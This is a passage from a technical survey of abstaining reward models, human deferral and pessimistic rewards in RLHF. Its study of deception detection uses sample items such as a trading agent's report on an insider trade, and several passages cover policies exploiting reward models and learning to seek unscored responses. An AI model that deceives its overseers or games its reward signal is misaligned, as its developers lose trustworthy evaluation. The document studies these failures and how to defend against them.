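With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's share becomes its probability divided by 1 + a, where a is the chance that the reviewer is right, and deferral's share becomes a / (1 + a). The system takes the option with the largest share. Suppose there is a 69% chance that people prefer response A to response B. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the shares are 0.36 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.47 for deferral, so the case goes to the reviewer. If the reviewer is right 60% of the time, the shares are 0.43, 0.19 and 0.38, so the system chooses A.

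Joint training matters most when the model is too simple to learn everything. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the cases fall into two groups, the expert is always right about the larger one, and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary. A classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither, but one trained jointly can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. A small reward model could likewise leave citations to reviewers and use its capacity for tone and clarity.

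The method's guarantee assumes a model flexible enough to represent the best rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that losses in this family fail a stricter test for restricted models. Even if some model in the restricted class could work with the expert without error, minimising the loss might not find it.

### Deferral in fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested deferral at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had rated every sentence, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

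The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the majority verdict of the rest. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence. They also recruited 475 people on Prolific, a platform for paid studies, without selecting for fact-checking skill. Each sentence received 5.5 human ratings on average, and the researchers took the majority rating as the human verdict.

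Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the human majority 80.6%. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 (92.4%) | (AI verdict used) |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |

The AI alone gets 1,513 + 169 = 1,682 sentences right, or 87.7%. Replacing its verdicts on the 280 uncertain sentences with human ones raises the total to 1,513 + 200 = 1,713, or 89.3%. Sending every sentence to people would have lowered accuracy by seven points, so the gain depends on which sentences people review. The uncertain sentences included just under half of the AI's 236 errors. The other 125 errors were in verdicts with higher confidence, which no person reviewed.

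The gain was expensive. The raters averaged 25.2 ratings an hour, so 5.5 ratings on each of 280 sentences take 61 hours. That is two hours of work for each additional correct verdict, or about $30 at $15 an hour. The error rates differ by 10.8 points, so under the deferral condition, review is worthwhile only if 5.5 ratings cost less than about a ninth of what an error costs.

Jain and colleagues attribute the result to the AI's confidence being fairly well calibrated and to human accuracy falling less than the AI's as that confidence dropped. They chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates it somewhat. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the finding doesn't depend on that exact threshold.

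### A broader test

A year later, a group also led by Jain tried the same idea on a wider set of tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, choices between two chatbot replies, requests to a household robot that might be unsafe, and transcripts in which an AI might be lying or sabotaging a task. The most common answer among three people counted as the human verdict.

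People were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%, but often on different ones.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect rule for choosing between the two would get everything right except the 22.0% that both got wrong, for an accuracy of 78.0%. Any actual rule gains only from the upper right cell and loses from the lower left:

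accuracy with deferral = AI accuracy + deferred items where only people are right − deferred items where only the AI is right

Sending a random half of the items to people would gain 6.35 points and lose 7.75. To improve on Sonnet, a rule has to pick more items that only people get right (12.7% of the total) than items that only Sonnet gets right (15.5%).

The rules that Shi and colleagues tested rarely managed this. They tried 260 configurations, each a combination of a dataset, a confidence signal, a calibration method, and a pairing of a model with assisted or unassisted people. Even with the best rule chosen after the fact for each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

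The better single source was sometimes the people and sometimes the AI, so that figure does not show that deferral made the AI worse. A developer also wouldn't always know in advance which source was better. Taking the more confident of the two verdicts raised accuracy on the 3,163 test items from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%. A perfect rule for choosing between the verdicts would have reached 79.1%, so the simple rule captured about 7% of the available gain.

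Training a rule on outcomes, as the theory of learning to defer recommends, did little better. The researchers trained a small predictor on the internal activations of another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to estimate from the question alone whether a person or the model was more likely to be right. It sent 95.8% of more than 3,000 questions to people and got 13 more right than a rule that always chose people.

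### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree most closely when their tasks are most similar. On the factual questions in Shi and colleagues' set, Sonnet alone scored 81.2%, people scored 80.4%, and the best of three deferral rules reached 86.2%. Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 89.2%, well above the people, and deferral added at most 0.4 points.

On other tasks, low confidence often failed to identify the cases where people were more accurate. On cultural knowledge questions where at most three of Sonnet's five sampled answers agreed and its final verdict differed from the people's, the people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. On reasoning puzzles that met the same conditions, Sonnet was right 17 times and the people 11 times. A developer who deferred to people in all such cases would get more correct verdicts on the cultural questions but fewer on the puzzles.

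Sonnet was also confidently wrong about safety. In one group of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. On 39 unsafe tasks where a human verdict would have corrected Sonnet, all five of its answers agreed, so the rule that takes the more confident verdict kept its wrong verdict. Across the three datasets about safety and deception, three deferral rules all missed the same human corrections, about 59% of those available, compared with only 3% or 4% on the other five datasets.

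Differences in method also explain some of the gap. Jain and colleagues tuned one threshold for one task, on the test data. Shi and colleagues fitted theirs on separate training items pooled across tasks, which is a fairer test but applies one threshold to very different problems. With Gemini, the pooled threshold sent only 54 of 3,163 items to people. Shi and colleagues also measured confidence with five samples instead of 50. They left out datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, so their items are harder than ordinary chatbot answers.

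The first study is good evidence that deferral can work on a task where someone has measured both error rates. The second shows that people can correct many AI errors on a wide range of tasks, but that the AI's uncertainty doesn't reliably indicate which ones. A developer should therefore have people judge a sample of each type of comparison, including types on which the reward model is confident, and set a separate threshold for each. Neither study trained a policy. Stronger models also now exist, so people may be able to correct a smaller share of a current judge's errors.

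One result favours human reviewers over a second AI. Although Gemini was slightly more accurate than the people on the test items, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. If the better answer were always chosen for each item, Sonnet and people together would score 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini.

### What to show reviewers

An AI judge has usually gathered some evidence before it abstains, and withholding that evidence from the reviewer seems wasteful. But a reviewer who sees the AI's conclusion may simply adopt it. This over-reliance is especially harmful on abstained cases, because the AI is so often wrong on them.

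Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the conditions.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
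| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the other two in its row, because the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters much more accurate where the AI was right and much less accurate where it was wrong, even though the interface warned them in several places that the AI could mislead them. Showing only the overall verdict and the AI's confidence also caused over-reliance, which a bonus for accuracy did not reduce. Evidence alone was the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy.

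In another condition, raters read two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Their accuracy did not improve where the AI was right or decline where it was wrong. They may have ignored the outputs, which were twice as long as the material in any other condition.

In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, the majority vote of people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Some of the gain over the earlier 89.3% came from practice, because people from all the previous rounds could take part. A later round separated the effect of practice from that of assistance. Individual raters without assistance scored 74.1% on the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Deferring to the majority vote of unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy overall, compared with 90.5% when raters saw the evidence and 88.9% when they saw everything,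 including verdicts and confidence. Assistance that helps new reviewers may not help experienced ones, so a developer should keep a group without assistance and repeat the comparison as reviewers improve.

Shi and colleagues found the same danger with two other designs. One showed three candidate answers in random order, with a rationale for each and no confidence figures. The other split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. Overall human accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, people who saw its candidate answers were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people working alone. The share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet thus fell from 12.7% to about 7%. The researchers did not establish that people were assigned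 to conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group. They also didn't test showing people evidence without answers.

In one item, for example, a trading agent had bought shares after an insider's tips, and its report to its manager mentioned the tips. Three people working alone correctly judged that the report was not deceptive. Three others saw candidate answers that included a rationale for calling the report an attempt to hide the true basis of the trade. All three judged it deceptive, though they were less confident on average than the first group.

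For a reward model, this suggests showing reviewers the prompt, both responses and any quotations the AI judge found, while hiding the score gap and the judge's verdict. If reviewers do see the verdict, they should record their own first. Reviewers also need the whole conversation. In another of Shi and colleagues' items, a chatbot's reply ended with a question about a film the user had watched. The original user preferred that reply, but reviewers who hadn't seen the earlier messages couldn't tell why the film came up.

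### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose a reward model makes 167,000 comparisons a day and abstains on 9% of them, or about 15,000. At 5.5 ratings per case, human reviewers would need to provide 82,500 ratings a day. At 25.2 ratings an hour, this would take about 3,270 hours, or some 545 people rating for six hours each. At $15 an hour, it would cost about $49,000 a day.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it uses a rating speed measured on a mostly easy set. In Jain and colleagues' follow-up, people who rated only the less certain sentences, with evidence to read, rated 14.8 an hour. At that speed, the same work would take about 5,570 hours.

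A team of 40 reviewers rating for six hours a day would produce about 3,550 ratings, enough for 650 cases with 5.5 ratings each or 3,550 cases with one. The fact-checking results favour giving each case one rating. On the 280 uncertain sentences, using the majority view of about 5.5 raters removed 10.8 errors per hundred sentences, or 2.0 per hundred ratings. Single raters in the next round were right 67.3% of the time, against 60.5% for the AI, so they would have removed 6.8 errors per hundred ratings. The two rates come from different groups of people, but the difference is large.

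Extra ratings add so little because raters tend to be wrong about the same sentences. If their errors were independent, the majority of five people who are each right 75.1% of the time would be right about 90% of the time, but the actual majority was right on 80.6% of sentences. A developer who still wants a majority of three can start with two ratings and add a third only when the first two disagree. This always gives the same result as collecting all three, and it takes 2.4 ratings on average if raters are independent and each right 75% of the time.

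When reviewers' time is limited, the developer can rank cases by the expected number of errors removed per hour of review. In the table of four comparisons above, suppose checking the fact takes 12 minutes and checking the proof takes a specialist an hour. Checking the fact removes 0.15 expected errors, or 0.75 per hour, while checking the proof removes 0.30 per hour. Reviewers should therefore check the fact first, even though the reward model is more uncertain about the proof. If a wrong verdict on the proof did three times as much harm as one on the fact, weighting by harm would raise the proof's figure to 0.90, and reviewers should check it first.

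The developer can first drop cases from human review if people divide evenly on them, such as the poems. It can treat these as ties, or write a rule where the dispute is about values. Cases that an AI judge decides reliably don't need human review either. Reviewers can also save time by ranking all the responses to a prompt at once instead of judging each pair separately.

A random sample of the dropped cases should still go to reviewers. Without this sample, the developer can't tell whether the reviewers' advantage on a type of case has changed, and a policy might learn which types never reach a person.

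### When reviewers should abstain

Jain and colleagues let raters say they could not confidently assess a sentence, but asked them to avoid that answer and counted it as an error. This makes sense for measuring accuracy. In training, it would make unsure raters guess, and the reward model would learn from their guesses as if they had known the answer.

The deferral condition also applies to reviewers. If a specialist errs on 10% of cases and consulting one counts as 0.2 of an error, a general reviewer should pass a case on when their chance of error exceeds 30%. The reason for abstaining also matters, because a specialist can supply missing expertise but cannot clear up an ambiguous prompt. If the two responses seem equally good, the reviewer can record a tie instead.

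Disagreement among reviewers is also an imperfect guide to which verdicts are wrong. In Shi and colleagues' data, agreement among the three reviewers ranked right verdicts above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence. Complete disagreement was more informative. One deferral rule chose the human verdict on 83 items where the three reviewers all gave different answers. This corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors and introduced 16 new ones, a net gain of one correct verdict, so a panel that splits this way should count as having abstained.

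### Returning the labels to the reward model

Reviewers usually finish long after the policy has moved on to the next batch, so their labels are mainly useful for improving the reward model. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this with a small number of human labels.

The method has a language model label every comparison, then trains a reward model on those labels. It then computes the reward gap for each training pair, counted as positive if the reward model agrees with the label. A large positive gap suggests that the label is right, and a large negative gap suggests that it is wrong. The method finds the point where the curve of sorted gaps bends towards the clearly positive ones. If that point is at 3, the method automatically reverses the labels of pairs with gaps below −3, and people label pairs from −3 upwards until the round's budget runs out.

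The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and the AI labels with the largest positive gaps. Later rounds include more of the AI labels with small gaps, as the labels become more reliable. Each round uses human labels for 4% of the pairs in a random quarter of the dataset.

The way labels were returned to the reward model greatly affected its accuracy. The table shows accuracy after five rounds when GPT-4o mini supplied the AI labels. Before the first round, accuracy was 75.0% on HH-RLHF and 74.7% on TL;DR.

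| Training data | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Human labels repeated, doubtful AI labels left out | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without repetition and filtering, the human labels were too few to outweigh the AI's mistakes, and five rounds of labelling achieved almost nothing. Repeating the human labels eight times worked less well than repeating them four times, especially in later rounds, probably because the reward model began to memorise them.

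Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with AI labels from GPT-4o and human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF. The researchers then used that reward model to relabel the whole dataset and trained a new one, which reached 91.8%. Policies trained on the relabelled data did slightly better than policies trained on the full set of human labels. An LLM judge preferred their answers to those of the starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the policies trained on human labels.

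No reviewer took part in these experiments, however. The "human" labels came from the datasets, but the researchers had first trained a reward model on them and reversed the ones it disagreed with (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). Labels cleaned by one reward model are easier for another to learn. They are also more consistent than real people would be on hard cases, as the 71.3% accuracy on uncertain sentences in the fact-checking study suggests. The experiments support repeating and filtering labels, but a developer should expect to need more than 6%.

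Automatically reversing labels is the riskiest step to copy. It relies on the reward model most where the model's scores most strongly contradict the label, but a confident error by the model would produce the same contradiction. A safer version would send a sample of those pairs to people before reversing the rest.

The cases that most need a correct verdict now can differ from those that would most improve the reward model. Cercola and colleagues choose comparisons for labelling by combining two scores. One favours strong responses, which the policy is likely to produce more often as it improves, and the other favours pairs whose outcome is hardest for the reward model to predict. On a two-variable mathematical test function, an equal mix needed the fewest comparisons to find the best point. They also note that in early work on RLHF, choosing comparisons purely by ensemble disagreement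 made results worse on some tasks.

Labels from abstained cases should not be used to calibrate the reward model. In the fact-checking study, the AI was wrong on 39.5% of the sentences sent to people and 12.3% of all sentences, so an error rate computed from reviewed cases alone would be more than three times the overall rate. Recalibration needs a separate random sample of all comparisons, and that sample must be kept out of training.

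## What reward the policy receives when the reward model abstains

A human label for an abstained case usually arrives after the policy has changed, and many abstained cases never get one. At the next update, the training algorithm will still raise the response's probability, lower it or leave it alone, depending on the fallback reward. If the developer doesn't choose a fallback reward, the way the training code handles the missing score determines it by default.

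### One group of four responses

Suppose the policy produces four responses to a prompt. The reward model scores three of them at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and abstains on the fourth. The algorithm uses leave-one-out baselines, as RLOO does, so a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. The table shows the four advantages under different fallbacks.

| Fallback for the fourth response | Scored 0.9 | Scored 0.6 | Scored 0.1 | Unscored |
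|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.65 | 0 |
| Zero | 0.67 | 0.27 | −0.40 | −0.53 |
| Average of the other three (0.53) | 0.49 | 0.09 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Pessimistic estimate (here 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

A reward of zero pushes down the probability of the unscored response more than that of the response the reward model judged to be poor. The unscored response has an advantage of 0 whether it is dropped or given the group average, but the average stays in the other responses' baselines and shrinks their advantages by a ninth. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm that subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, using the average raises the other advantages by about 15% instead, because an extra value exactly at the mean lowers the standard deviation. GRPO also applies the KL penalty separately from the reward, so the penalty still pulls the probability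 of a response with an advantage of 0 towards its value under the reference policy.

The developer can also set the response aside until a person has judged it, but by then the label may have no effect. If proximal policy optimisation or GRPO limits updates to 20%, a favourable label has no effect on a response whose probability has already risen by more than 20% since the policy produced it.

Suppose the three scores are instead −0.9, −0.6 and −0.1. Dropping the fourth response still gives it an advantage of 0, but assigning it a reward of zero gives it an advantage of +0.53, the highest in the group. The policy then learns to produce more of a response that the reward model did not score. The sign can also flip when the reward model's preferences stay the same. Subtracting 1 from every score in the first group changes no Bradley–Terry probability, but it moves the advantage of the zero-reward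 response from −0.53 to +0.47.

Giving the policy a reward of zero when the reward model abstains is neutral only if the rewards for the policy's alternative responses average zero. Zero is the lowest possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and the highest on a scale from −1 to 0.

When a preference model abstains, the missing number is the gap between two responses. A gap of zero does not depend on where the scale starts, but filling it in still treats the pair as a tie. If response A leads B by 0.8 and C by 1.0, and the model abstains on A against D, leaving that pair out gives A an average advantage of 0.9. Filling in a zero lowers the average to 0.6.

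The same problem arises when the policy abstains instead of the reward model. *TIAR* (2026) argues that TruthRL's fixed reward of zero for declining treats all questions as equally difficult. It proposes a reward of 1 − 2p instead, where p is the share of the policy's attempts at a question that succeed. The reward for declining is then +1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) keeps a fixed reward for stopping early but treats it as a setting that controls how often the policy stops.

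### Testing the group average

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried the group average in training. Their policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, produced eight responses per prompt, and two LLM judges rated each response from 1 to 5 against a list of criteria. In the main medical experiments, if the two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points, the response received the average reward of the group's remaining responses. The researchers tested the policy on HealthBench, a set of health conversations.

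Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a score of 0.307. The score rose to 0.347 with the fallback used on the roughly 5% of responses where the two judges disagreed most, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. For a second pair of judges, weighted by their confidence, the score rose from 0.330 to 0.364.

The results depended heavily on how often the fallback applied. The table shows scores for the first pair of judges on 1,000 of the test questions. The untrained policy scored 0.266 on these questions.

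| Responses given the group average | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
| 14% | 0.251 |

Changing the reward of 2% of responses should do little harm, so the drop to 0.273 suggests that scores vary considerably between training runs. The researchers also chose the 5% setting after seeing these scores. On science questions, where they trained five policies for each method, the fallback scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that the group average can work in practice, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

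Liu and colleagues also warn that the rule may discard cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem. Suppose seven medical answers get 4 from both judges, and an eighth gets 4 from one judge and 1 from the other, which noticed a dangerous dose. Averaging gives the eighth answer 2.5, below the others' 4, so its advantage is negative. The fallback gives it an advantage of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the warning. A person should see the case if one judge's objection could be that serious.

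### Rewards that exist but nobody sees

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the agent sees every reward it earns. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that takes actions, moves between states and collects rewards. The monitored version adds a monitor, a second process that determines whether the agent sees the reward or only the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". The agent should still maximise the total true reward, including rewards it never sees.

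*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves. The agent no longer sees rewards, but the supervisor would still give the same ones if present, so the task has not changed. Similarly, a response has some true quality whether or not the reward model scores it.

An unseen reward gives no evidence about an action's value, so recording it as zero can bias the agent's estimate. Suppose one action always earns 1 but the agent sees that reward only a quarter of the time, while another always earns 0.5 and the agent always sees it. An agent that records unseen rewards as zero estimates the first action's value at 0.25 and chooses the second. If it averages only the rewards it sees, it estimates both values correctly.

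Leaving out cases where the reward model abstains does not help if the agent never sees the reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which reduces its reward. The best plan is to take the large coin without pushing the button, because the reward counts even if the agent doesn't see it. An agent that assumes untested actions have high rewards never discovers this. It takes the nearer coin without seeing the reward, so it has no reason to lower its expectations and does the same again. In RLHF, human labels are like the button, since they cost money and their only benefit is information.

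Kazemipour and colleagues have a cautious agent treat any reward it can never observe as the lowest possible. In their illustration, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. The cautious agent takes the gold because that path has the best guaranteed outcome, but it misses the treasure if there was one.

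Assuming the worst too early also makes the agent avoid actions whose rewards it could have seen with more effort. The researchers' algorithm therefore alternates between trying to observe every observable reward and acting on what the agent knows while assuming the worst about the rest. For a reward model, the equivalent would be to send a sample of unfamiliar responses to reviewers before giving all such responses a low reward.

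The framework assumes that the monitor either shows the true reward or shows nothing. A reward model with a reject option does not meet this condition, because the scores it does give can be wrong.

### A robot that waters plants

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) used a simulated robot to compare ways of handling unseen rewards. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these rewards only on steps when it asks for monitoring, and each request carries a penalty of 0.2.

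When the training algorithm replaced unseen rewards with zero, the robot learned to ask for monitoring at every step. Watering a dry plant earned 0.8 with monitoring but seemed to earn nothing without it. Over an episode of 100 steps, constant monitoring subtracts 20 points from the robot's total reward, about as much as it can earn from watering. When the algorithm ignored steps with unseen rewards, the robot asked for monitoring only when it watered. The third method trained a model on the observed rewards and used its predictions as the reward at every step. With this method, the robot soon stopped asking for monitoring and behaved almost optimally.

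Predicted rewards can also be wrong. In another test, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. The right half also contained cacti, which the robot should not water. The reward predictor had no training examples of cacti, and the robot watered them about as often as the other plants.

To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward predictors and optimised the policy against the worst of every ten they sampled. Without this training, the robot watered one unfamiliar type of plant about four times per episode. With it, the robot watered that type at a fifth of that rate, and watered familiar plants slightly more often than before. The evidence comes mainly from that one unfamiliar type, because the robot rarely or never watered the others even without the cautious training. The original rate for that type was also uncertain (between 0.8 and 8 times per episode).

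### Pessimism as partial abstention

Abstention as described so far is all or nothing. A pessimistic reward model instead keeps giving scores but lowers them as its uncertainty grows. Hahami and colleagues derive a general formula for how far to lower them. They start from a distribution of plausible rewards r for a response, such as the scores from an ensemble, and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a worse distribution. The adversary pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

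effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the original distribution. The adversary's best strategy multiplies the probability of each plausible reward by exp(−r/β), which shifts weight towards the low ones.

Three common rules follow from the formula. If β is very large, changing the distribution costs too much and the effective reward is the ordinary average. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest plausible reward, which gives the worst-case rule. In between, expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives

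effective reward = mean − variance / (2β) + further terms

The further terms vanish if the plausible rewards follow a bell curve, which leaves the variance penalty.

For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give the fourth response in the earlier group a score of 1 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

| β | Effective reward | Variance penalty alone | Advantage using the effective reward |
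|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | +0.26 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | +0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 | −0.45 |

The policy still learns to favour the response when pessimism is mild, but learns to avoid it when pessimism is strong. At β = 0.05, the variance penalty gives a reward far below the lowest score from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

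The simplest choice for β is the coefficient of the KL penalty in the policy's training, although the two need not be equal. The resulting reduction in reward can be severe. With both at 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 across the reward models' scores lowers the reward by 0.45 and makes the response 90 times less probable under the best policy. The reward models also need a common zero point, as with any measure of spread in single scores.

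### Experiments with uncertain rewards

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) multiplies each response's KL penalty by the variance of its score. A response that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 in reward if the variance is 0.1 and 2.3 if it is 1. The policy therefore stays closer to the reference policy where scores are less reliable.

The experiments covered seven combinations of a language model and a reward model, each with 80 policies trained using the new penalty and 80 using the ordinary one. Average reward was nearly the same under both penalties, but fewer policies trained with the new one ended up worse than the reference policy. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, the share fell from 29% to 5%. With Mistral-7B and scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash, it fell from 36% to 7%. In three other combinations, it fell by only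 five to seven percentage points.

In six of the seven combinations, the reward model gave a range for each response, the training reward was a random number from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The training rewards were therefore correct on average by construction. This setup tests whether a policy can cope with random noise, but not whether it will exploit a consistent error. The GPT-2 experiment is more informative because a larger, separate reward model supplied the true rewards. However, its only comparison was with the ordinary penalty, and a uniformly stronger penalty might have had some of the same effect.

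*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the advantage instead of reducing the reward. Its reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, and conformal calibration on labelled cases sets how wide the range must be. The wider the range, the closer the method moves the response's advantage to 0. In effect, the method partly drops an uncertain response, whereas the variance penalty lowers the response's reward towards the worst case.

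An example with four answers to a request for a brief tip illustrates the problem. The reward model gives a good, concise answer 8 and a long answer full of buzzwords 20, and the group's mean is 9. Under GRPO, the long answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. If the method estimates a noise variance of 100 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others, its formulas reduce the long answer's advantage to about +0.40. They also lower the good answer's advantage to −0.22, because the method still uses the ordinary group mean, which the unreliable score of 20 has inflated. The other two answers average 4, so the good answer would get a positive advantage if the long one were dropped.

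The experiments measured how well the reward model predicts labelled scores on the half of the test cases where it is most confident. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Random half, ordinary model | Best competing method | Conformal reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
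| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Selecting by confidence helps a great deal, and the new method selects slightly better than its closest competitors. But each method picks its own half, and R² depends partly on how much the labels in that half vary. Pan and colleagues leave fuller tests of policy training to future work and note that calibration may fail when the policy's responses shift.

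Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the reward model itself to be pessimistic. They sample many responses, pick the one the reward model scores highest, and train the model to lower that score relative to a reference response. The model must still predict the human comparisons in its training data, so high scores remain only where the data support them. They then trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise online posts and had an LLM judge compare the policies' summaries with ones written by people.

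| Reward model | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on ordinary rewards collapsed, but the one trained on pessimistic rewards did not. This is the most direct evidence that pessimism can prevent a policy from exploiting a reward model. However, the best result with pessimism was barely above the ordinary method's 40.2%, so on this task pessimism replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it.

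### Good responses that pessimism suppresses

The main objection to pessimism is that it penalizes good responses when the reward model is uncertain about them. Suppose a familiar proof has an estimated reward of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a novel proof has an estimate of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. At β = 0.1, the variance penalty lowers the familiar proof's reward to 0.89 and the novel proof's to 0.20, so the policy learns to avoid the novel proof even if it is better. The penalty also can't distinguish a good novel proof from a worthless response that exploits the reward model, because both get the same reward if their estimates and standard deviations match.

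Xu and colleagues found this loss in their experiments. Their best policy had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, compared with 9 for the ordinary policy trained with a KL penalty. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, because together they ruled out good policies far from the reference.

A more selective penalty might restrict the policy less. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that the usual KL penalty is too restrictive because it applies to the probability of every token. They instead penalise responses that are outliers in the reward model's internal representation, and prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism. In their experiments, responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers, while normal responses from trained policies were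 not. Under this penalty, a policy could change its wording freely as long as the response wasn't an outlier, but a good response of a new kind might still be one and be penalised.

Pessimism is easier to justify when wrongly rewarding a response could do serious harm, as with medical doses, than when the likely result is a dull poem. If the reward model is uncertain because people disagree about which of two responses is better, a low reward punishes the policy for a disagreement it did not cause, and scoring the responses as a tie is more accurate. If it is uncertain because a response is unfamiliar, a low reward is reasonable as a temporary measure, provided that some of these responses still go to a judge who can tell whether they are good.

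## Whether policies learn to seek or avoid abstention

If responses the reward model abstains on receive more reward than scored ones, training makes the policy produce more of them, and the reward model scores a shrinking share of the policy's output. If they receive less reward, the policy produces fewer of them. This is good if the policy shifts to responses the reward model can judge, but bad if it shifts to responses the reward model confidently misjudges.

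### Three premises

The argument that a policy will seek abstention has three premises: the policy sometimes produces responses on which the reward model abstains, its choice of response to a prompt affects whether the reward model abstains, and the fallback reward exceeds what the policy would otherwise earn on that prompt. When all three hold, training makes unscored responses more common, as it does any well-rewarded response. The policy doesn't need to know that the reward model can abstain, or to want to avoid being scored.

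Telling a language model the payoffs may have very little effect on how often it declines to answer. In a test described in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers told leading language models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to decline, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty rose from 1 to 100. But training a model on such payoffs can change how often it declines, sometimes within a few updates.

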